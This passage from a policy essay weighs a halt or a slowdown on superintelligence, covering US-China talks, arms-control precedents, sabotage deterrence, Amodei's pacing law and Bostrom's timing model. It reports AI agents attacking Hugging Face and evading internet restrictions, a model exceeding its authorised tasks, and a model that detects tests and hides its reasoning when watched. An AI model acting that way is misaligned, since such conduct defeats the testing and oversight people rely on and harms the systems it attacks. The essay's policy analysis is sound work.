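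Vice President JD Vance said, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," but he was not proposing a ban. The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation* shows that he was criticising AI companies, and Amodei in particular, for asking governments to control what the companies themselves were building. He objected to a "one-world governance structure" for AI and wanted the companies to give other businesses tools to defend themselves against hacking. Still, Digi24 notes that Vance, unlike Trump, was willing to consider that the danger might be real.

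Another president could take a different view. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called on Congress in November to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. An American law would show China that the United States was prepared to restrain itself, though it would not bind China.

### The Chinese position

Chinese leaders speak more favourably about controlling AI. Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He had made a similar point at the White House in September. Financial Express' *US-China talks* reports that Xi described healthy competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, without winners and losers.

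China prefers to make rules through the United Nations. In September its foreign ministry said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, but that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026).

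None of this is a proposal for a halt. A government can support human control and still build more capable AI as fast as it can. In the example, the country that is behind gains most from a joint halt, which would give China a reason to propose one. But a halt could also make China's disadvantage permanent, especially if American companies could keep using better models and larger stocks of chips. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators already thought the United States had sought talks because it feared losing its lead, and that they expected more controls on Chinese AI. They would probably be as suspicious of an American proposal for a halt.

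### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and South China Morning Post (2026) reported that a formal dialogue between their governments would follow. The dialogue began in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. People have compared this channel to the Cold War telephone hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

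The United States and China do not use the same name for their dialogue. According to the White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), both leaders agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, refers to AI throughout. This difference hardly matters for a hotline, but a treaty against superintelligence would need both governments to mean the same thing by the word.

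In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, suggests they also discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Shared tests might help the two governments reach a similar view of the risk, and they are unlikely to agree on a halt without one. But the tests would not stop anybody from building a superintelligence.

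Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed on 19 November that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. This is broader than the understanding Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that no written statement from the Shenzhen talks includes this agreement, so it is hard to know exactly what either leader promised.

Officials had scheduled the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December, neither government appears to have publicly confirmed that it took place. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

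The two countries are still trying to hold each other back. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. China threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent argues that American laboratories need to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. The chip controls make it harder for the two sides to trust each other, but they would also give the United States something valuable to offer, since China might accept inspections in return for chips.

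The UN is unlikely to impose a halt on the United States and China. Sam Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council about AI on 23 September, according to the Associated Press, but both countries can veto its resolutions. If the two countries did agree to a halt, Scher and colleagues expect that nearly all others would follow.

### Have states held back before?

States have given up dangerous technologies before, but usually when it cost the most powerful ones less than a halt on superintelligence would.

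| Case | Did the leading states restrain themselves? | What could a cheat gain? | How could others find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No, they kept their weapons | Nuclear weapons | Inspections, mostly of declared sites |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, on paper | A weapon of doubtful military value | Spies and defectors |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Cheaper chemicals | Measurements of the air |
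| Restraint on human cloning | Yes | Very little | A child would have to be born |
| Halt on superintelligence | They would have to | Possibly decisive power | Inspections of large sites; spies and witnesses for the rest |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 suited both superpowers because they could keep their own bombs while discouraging others from building any. Other countries received help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament, and many could rely on a nuclear-armed ally. Inspectors had limited powers. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a complex they had been visiting for years. The International Atomic Energy Agency then developed stronger but voluntary inspection rules. A superintelligence treaty could copy the inspections and the help with civilian technology, but the United States and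 China could not exempt themselves.

A more encouraging parallel is the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. Both sides gave up a whole class of missiles and destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years, which would have seemed very unlikely a decade earlier. But these missiles were only a small part of either arsenal, so neither side risked defeat by giving them up. The treaty ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating. Trump also complained that China, which had never signed, could build as many such missiles as it liked. A halt between the United States and China could also fail if one accused the other of cheating, or if a country outside the agreement kept developing superintelligence.

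The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst precedent for supporters of a halt. It opened for signature in 1972 with no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments officially responsible for looking after the treaty, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time the treaty took effect. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the size of the programme only after a leading scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

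The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a great power can keep a very large project going for years after promising to stop, even when thousands of people know about it, and that the promise alone achieved little. The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, largely because it thought they added little to its nuclear forces, while Soviet leaders seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Superintelligence would be far more tempting to develop than biological weapons. However, a big cluster of chips is easier to recognise than a biological weapons plant, which can look like a vaccine factory.

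The Montreal Protocol of 1987 worked much better. Countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and have eliminated nearly all production of them. Scientists could measure the damage, manufacturers were developing substitutes, and American officials calculated that the United States would benefit from cutting these chemicals even if it acted alone. The treaty restricted trade with countries outside it, and rich countries later paid poorer ones to comply. Scientists could also detect cheating from far away. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

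The payments and trade restrictions could be useful in an AI treaty, and Scher and colleagues propose something similar for chips. But air monitoring cannot detect a secret training run. Superintelligence also has no obvious substitute, although narrower AI systems could provide some of the benefits people want from it. And if MIRI is right, it would be too late by the time anyone could clearly measure the damage.

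Restraint on human cloning has lasted since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, without a worldwide treaty. There is no confirmed case of a cloned human. Countries negotiated for several years but could not agree whether to forbid only the birth of cloned babies or also the cloning of embryos for research, and in 2005 the UN settled for a nonbinding declaration. Many countries have their own bans, most scientists find human cloning repugnant, and early attempts would probably produce many deaths and deformities. Most importantly, a country with cloned babies would have no advantage over its neighbours.

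The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" correctly says that societies sometimes choose not to use a technology. Their restraint on human cloning is weak evidence that they would also give up a technology that might bring wealth and military power. The failed cloning treaty may be a better guide, since governments that all opposed the worst outcome still couldn't agree on how much earlier research to forbid.

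### Threatening sabotage instead

Some strategists hope to restrain the race without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that states would sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominating the world through AI. They would fear that the rival might gain the power to dictate terms to them or lose control of the system. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

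A state might begin by spying on the project and then secretly sabotage a training run. If that didn't work, it could attack the data centre or its power supply with cyberweapons, and finally with missiles. A government that expected all this would have little reason to attempt the project. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat already exists to some extent, since data centres are vulnerable and major powers have the means to attack them.

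In the example with a 2% risk, suppose that successful sabotage leaves the racing country with a payoff of 4, slightly less than it would have had from a joint halt. Racing is then no longer worthwhile if sabotage has more than about a 74% chance of success. That would be hard to achieve against a well-defended project, because the defenders could keep copies of the model elsewhere and divide the work among several sites.

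Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the strategy appeared. In nuclear deterrence, a country promises to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first, based on what it believes is happening inside a rival's computers. That belief could easily be wrong, since even OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know much less than the company. If the agency waited for better evidence, the project might succeed before the country acted.

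The threat also has to be believable. A cyberattack that ruins a training run might pass for an accident, but missile strikes would carry the same risk of war as the use of force under the draft treaty. A government might doubt that its rival would launch them, which would weaken the deterrent.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, argues that such threats won't deter anyone until, at the least, both sides know which actions would provoke an attack and can see those actions in time to respond. A limit on training compute would be a clearer trigger than "a bid for dominance", though it would be reached much earlier. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves recommend clear rules of escalation, data centres far from cities, and inspections that protect secrets.

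Two rivals that had agreed on all this would already have much of a treaty. Similarly, in the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union first threatened each other with destruction and only later negotiated limits on the weapons involved. Sabotage could lead to an AI agreement in the same way, by convincing each government that it could not win the race safely. The new incident channel might then be useful for more than accidents. Scher and colleagues also keep sabotage as a last resort, so the two plans differ partly in whether the threats come before or after the agreement.

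But MAIM is mainly a way to stop one country from getting too far ahead. If the United States and China advanced at the same speed, neither might feel threatened enough to attack, and both could build superintelligence without knowing how to control it. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. If he is right, a balance of power between the two countries would not be enough to protect either.

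## Is slowing down enough, or could delay itself do harm?

Neither the US nor the Chinese government supports a halt, but many of the people who build AI want to slow its development. A slowdown has a practical advantage over a treaty because a single country, or even a single company, can start one. Supporters of a ban reply that a slowdown would provide far too little extra time, while some opponents of both a ban and a slowdown think any long delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

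### The case for pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the American frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development, as Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. They also wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They wanted a way to slow development, but did not ask anyone to slow it yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly welcomed the letter.

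Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, find three claims in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be very risky, and having the option to slow down is a good way to manage that risk. They are unsure about all three but think the government should take cheap steps to prepare now, because these would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

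AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed, and the first of its four options is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Amodei uses the word more narrowly, to mean slowing down without stopping, so that companies have time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm that it is safe.

Amodei's own position changed quickly. In June, he proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments test frontier models much as they test aircraft. He thought tougher measures might become necessary once AI resembled nuclear material that could be made into weapons, but he didn't want to adopt them before the evidence justified it. By September he wanted to go further, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12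 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend it on alignment, better tests, more careful daily operations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. His September plan began with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by joint limits among companies in democratic countries and, if possible, coordination with China.

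In the second part of his essay, on 30 November, he turned this into five principles for a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
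3. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees.
4. The wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model may help improve its successors would be mandatory, except for safety research.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values.

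The law would apply only to frontier companies. States could set stricter rules, and a company that complied could still be liable for harm it caused.

The capability thresholds could restrict companies much more than the waiting period would, because a company that never managed to improve its safety methods could never cross the next threshold. Amodei's law could work like the conditional prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* if the thresholds were strict, but it might change very little if they were lenient.

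Boaz Barak of OpenAI similarly wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor other AI, and by keeping misaligned systems below the level at which they could endanger the world. As monitoring improved, developers could safely allow more capable systems. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Being Against Handoverism* that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

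### Why Amodei rejects a full stop

Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build the technology first is a reason to oppose an American halt that China ignores, but not one that China joins. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if everyone took part. Mowshowitz suspects he would not. If so, Amodei's argument against a pause must rest on the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely.

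Amodei's belief that good choices by developers and governments can make the risk "very small" is the weakest part of the argument. It may well be true of today's models. But the case for a halt rests on the claim that methods which work on weaker systems may fail on a superintelligence, and his confidence is no reason to reject that claim. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but the promise is hard to rely on because he gives no test that would show the company was wrong.

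### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI paused or delayed its work several times. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning for its latest models in August, and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. In September it stopped training its most capable models after another of its agents evaded internet restrictions. It promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Then it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters.

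These pauses delayed OpenAI and probably cost it money. But the company released the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September even though outside testers had told it that they could not determine whether the model was safe. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that they were unsure because Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it.

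Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release from February to June. Amodei later estimated that the company had lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. In the autumn Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic used the time to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

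Outsiders cannot easily check whether the delay was real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that it alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. But Anthropic disclosed the delay in its share prospectus in October, a month before Amodei presented it as an example for others. That suggests the delay was real, since a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. Even so, customers noticed little of the slowdown, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

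Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a company that stopped alone for half a year would probably fall out of the leading group. OpenAI's safety rules have allowed for this pressure since 2025. Rodriguez notes that the company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection.

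The events of 2026 show that companies will accept delays of weeks, and sometimes months, especially after something has gone wrong. But no frontier company has stopped long enough to fall clearly behind. Amodei himself thinks self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

Anthropic's lobbying gives people a reason to doubt Amodei, though. In a social media post that Common Dreams (2026) reproduces, Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI praises the November essay but argues that people should now judge Anthropic on its actions. The only federal bill it had supported was an industry draft that would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models. As an easy test, Bullock suggests that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

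### How much time would the waits buy?

A 75-day wait for a new model delays progress by much less than 75 days, because researchers keep using the old model. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would triple it. In 75 days with the old model, researchers do what would have taken 50 days with the new one, so they lose 25 days. With a 14-day wait, they would lose less than five days. The loss is greater when the new model is a bigger improvement.

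*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives more detailed estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. If every improvement had to wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, AI research would be fully automated about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. Postponing pre-training by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because all other research would continue. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low.

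Even the longest of these delays is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. An agency would have to make the wait much longer, or set strict capability thresholds, to gain that much time. Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour would not help a driver who cannot see the edge, and he thinks the 14-day wait is more like slowing to 85. Bernie Sanders similarly describes a car racing towards a cliff. The comparison is fair if nobody can learn where the edge is. Amodei believes researchers can learn this by studying current models, in which case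 slowing down would also give them more time to find the edge.

Greg Casar replied to the November essay that blog posts were nice but laws were better, and that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Neither reply shows that a waiting period would be harmful. If it delayed superintelligence by even a few months, governments would have a little more time to negotiate the ban Miotti wants. A waiting period would be harmful if legislators treated it as a solution and took no further action.

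### Can anyone approve models one at a time?

Much of Amodei's plan depends on someone being able to judge whether a particular model is safe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can do this yet. Their essay, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, was published on the same day as Amodei's. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will not cause serious harm. According to Common Dreams, they warn that approval based on such judgements could become "safety-washing", in which companies carry on as dangerously as before but with official endorsement.

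The tests of GPT-6 Astra support them. If a model can often tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it is safe, and a regulator would have had the same difficulty as OpenAI's testers. The regulator could have refused approval because of the doubt, but Amodei's second principle is to block models that present an unacceptable risk, and a law would need to specify what happens when nobody can tell whether a model does. The rule would allow most releases if doubt counted in the company's favour, and might stop development altogether if doubt counted against it.

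Mowshowitz, whose worry is more practical, expects that a company could, if it wanted, meet the legal requirements with a risk assessment that revealed little. Embedded evaluators should make this harder, but he reports that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Freedom Bunker quotes a contrasting objection to the plan from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He says that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it, and that large companies would end up writing the rules.

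The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector could measure computing use without judging whether any model was safe. But the cap would treat harmless and dangerous research alike, and officials would have to decide which work counted as research. Lifland still wants governments to be able to block individual models. He accepts that governments would often have to make contested decisions, but trusts them more than companies judging their own products.

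### Cures, growth and investment

The most obvious harm of delay is that people would wait longer for any benefits from AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. About 62 million people die each year, so if AI could eventually prevent even a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would lead to about six million more deaths.

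That calculation assumes that limited AI capability is holding medicine back. In his June essay, Amodei writes that a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European approval process, and that without reform, AI would overload it. Faster approval might therefore save more time than a pause of a year or two would lose.

A halt on new frontier models would also leave people free to use existing ones, which Rodriguez thinks could still transform science, medicine and the economy. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* makes the same point about *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years. Current AI could drive years of growth as companies built more data centres and learned to use it. This is a good answer to fears about a short pause, but it is less convincing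 for a halt of several decades, because people would probably have found most of the uses of today's models by then.

A pause might also be hard to end. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that rapid progress depends on enormous investment, which depends on momentum. If a pause scared investors away, development might continue only as fast as chips became cheaper. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

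Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds it hard to believe that humanity would forget about something so valuable. She compares this worry to a person on fire not wanting the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks too much regulation would do far less harm than too little. She is persuasive that interest wouldn't disappear permanently, since investors returned to AI after earlier disappointments. But they took years to return, and Scher and colleagues' treaty would let either superpower veto an end to the halt. Political deadlock seems more likely than a lack of money to cause a very long halt.

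### Would careful developers lose their lead?

If only the most careful developers slow down, less careful ones may build the most powerful systems. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a worldwide pause but opposes telling careful companies to stop on their own or telling their safety-minded employees to quit. He thinks the push for a worldwide pause will probably fail, and if it does, he wants people who take alignment seriously to be working at the leading companies.

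Mowshowitz disagrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He thinks anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that people who leave the companies and raise the alarm have clearly had an effect. Elsewhere he argues that Anthropic, by racing to set a good example, encourages its rivals to race too. Alexander's argument, like Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, is convincing only if careful developers can make superintelligence much safer than careless ones can.

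A country that slows down may lose less of its lead than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China's lag of 6 to 7 months would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow American ones closely. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and benefit from leaked ideas. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from.

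Delaying public releases would barely reduce the American lead over China and might even increase it, since Chinese developers would have to wait for new models to learn from. But it would not slow the development of dangerous systems, because American companies could keep improving their models in private. Limits on computing power would slow that development, but they would also reduce the lead. The reduction might be modest, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computation, so a company that gives up half its chips loses much less than half its progress.

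This suggests that the United States could slow down for some months without a treaty, but not that it could do so for several years. Lifland believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research at once to show that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

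### Less to learn from weaker models

Amodei says working on alignment in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, a halt that comes too early would freeze research when there is little to discover. In the debate over the 2023 pause letter, Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reported that many people who feared AI still opposed a six-month pause. They expected companies to need that long to prepare their next models anyway, and feared a compute overhang when the pause ended.

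The argument has become much weaker since then. Models now deceive, cheat and attack other companies' computers, so researchers have plenty of dangerous behaviour to study. They might learn more from the next generation, but that will be true of every generation before superintelligence, so it can't justify always waiting for one more before slowing down.

### Bostrom's model of the best time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the most systematic case for limiting delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people alive now. Since they will all eventually die without a radical advance in medicine, he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

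In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy young adult in a rich country, they might live about 1,400 more years. If the chance of catastrophe is p, building it gives people an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 as long as p is below about 97%.

That result compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it doesn't rule out waiting. Bostrom's fuller models add progress in safety, differences in the quality of life and a preference for benefits that come sooner. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

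A simpler model shows why the speed of safety research matters so much. Suppose a share m of people die each year from ordinary causes, and the risk from superintelligence starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate s, so that after t years it is p = p₀e^(−st). The chance that somebody alive today lives to see superintelligence and survives it is e^(−mt)(1 − p). It is highest when the risk has fallen to m ÷ (m + s). With m at 0.75%, roughly the world's current death rate, and a starting risk of 20%, the model gives these results:

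| Time for research to halve the risk (illustrative) | Best length of wait | Risk at the end of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.2 years | 1.1% |
| 5 years | 9.8 years | 5.1% |
| 20 years | 3.4 years | 17.8% |
| 50 years | No wait | 20% |

The best wait is longest when research lowers the risk at a moderate pace. A short wait is enough if the risk falls quickly, and waiting is pointless if it falls very slowly. A higher starting risk also justifies a longer wait. If the risk starts at 40% and halves every five years, the best wait is nearly 15 years.

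Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that superintelligence would bring enormous benefits. If it raised average remaining life from 40 years to just 60, building it immediately would be better than never building it only if the risk of it killing everyone were below 33%. Narrower AI might also provide much of the medical benefit, so people would lose less by waiting. The young and the old also have conflicting interests that an average doesn't show, because a child is more likely than an 80-year-old to live through a ten-year delay.

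The most important assumption is that only people alive now count. Bostrom himself calculated in 2003 that if every possible future life matters equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Most people probably give future generations some weight but would not accept a conclusion that extreme. Even a modest weight would favour a much longer wait than the table suggests, provided research kept reducing the risk.

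Neither calculation accounts for consent. Some people might accept a 20% chance of dying soon in return for a chance of living for centuries. A developer who builds superintelligence makes that choice for everyone else, including the 30% of Americans who said in a Bryson Gillette poll that they never want anyone to build it.

### Should a halt begin now or at about human level?

Stopping at about human level would give researchers the most help, because AI systems could do much of the alignment research. But those systems would also be harder to control than today's, easier to misuse, and closer to starting a rapid loop of self-improvement. Stopping now would avoid most of these dangers but might slow progress on alignment.

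Suppose, again for illustration, that the risk from superintelligence is 20%. A ten-year halt starting now would reduce it to 5% if the risk halved every five years. A three-year halt starting when AI reaches human level would reduce it to 2.5% if AI help halved the risk every year. The later halt is better if governments start it in time. But the earlier halt is safer if there is more than about a 14% chance that they miss the right moment and face the original 20% risk, or if human-level systems have more than about a 2.6% chance of causing a catastrophe before or during the later halt. The earlier halt also lasts seven years longer, and ordinary deaths during those years count in favour of stopping later.

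Missing the moment seems quite likely. AI capabilities improve so unevenly that there may be no clear point at which a system reaches human level, and companies could pass it in private. Rodriguez reports that an Anthropic co-founder thinks AI could be improving itself without human involvement as early as 2027. The company that first reached this point would have the strongest commercial reasons to continue. The two dates have moved closer together since 2023. If METR is right that AI already makes Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast, a halt in 2027 would leave researchers with far more useful assistants than a halt in 2023 would have.

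A very early halt is harder to sustain than a later one because it has to last longer. Better training methods could make a compute cap less effective within a few years, and governments might lose patience before researchers had solved alignment. But stopping too early is easier to correct than stopping too late, because governments can allow development to resume but might not get another chance to stop it.

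Even a later halt would need preparation now. Amodei wrote in June that Congress can take several years to act, and AI may change completely in that time. Legislators who prefer to wait could pass a law that takes effect when evaluators embedded in a company find that AI is doing a specified share of its research without human direction. Companies would argue about how to measure that share, but it would be better to have that argument before any of them reached it.

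## Do these proposals neglect dangers that come sooner?

Most of these proposals aim to prevent a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. Some critics say that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and helps the industry advertise itself. Others accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but expect it to come from weaker systems, which a ban on superintelligence would leave in use.

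### Attention and hype

Within days of the 2023 pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered it in a statement from DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute. Their 2021 paper, known as *Stochastic Parrots*, had warned about large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They said the letter ignored harms already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data to build products that enriched a few firms, synthetic media was spreading widely, and a small number of people were gaining too much power.

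They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including artists, gig workers and those traumatised by filtering AI models' output. They objected to describing AI as a powerful mind because this shifts responsibility from the builder to the product.

Their claim that the letter addressed no present harms goes too far, since the letter also asked for new regulators and liability rules. But a six-month pause on training larger models would have done nothing for someone whose job was to filter an existing model's output.

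AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also argues that companies attract investment by promising that AGI is close, and that warnings of extinction have much the same effect because they make flawed products look all-powerful. It says the warnings also strengthen the case for racing China and reduce the political debate to whether AI should go faster or slower, which leaves out nurses and parents, who know what AI does in a hospital or a classroom. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and calls the idea of existential risk primarily an ideological distraction from surveillance and the concentration of computing power.

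Hanna and Bender (2025) say in *The Myth of AGI* that promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed. This is evidence that the promises can weaken regulation, but not that the warnings do.

Part of the argument about hype is weaker now than when it was made. AI Now cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and it called the models of the time shallow. That description is much harder to apply to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But the complaint about present harms doesn't depend on AI being weak, because a highly capable model can still reject job applicants unfairly.

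*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into two steps. Warnings about existential risk would have to increase hype and investment, and the hype would then have to distract people from present harms. Neither step is obvious. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and the investment may instead have caused the warnings. Calls for a ban would also make poor advertising, because a company may profit from the impression that its product is powerful but is unlikely to profit from a law against building the next one.

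*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both the risks of superintelligence and the dangers that come sooner. In principle they can, but parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited money. It would take evidence to establish whether concern about one displaces concern about the other.

### What the survey experiments found

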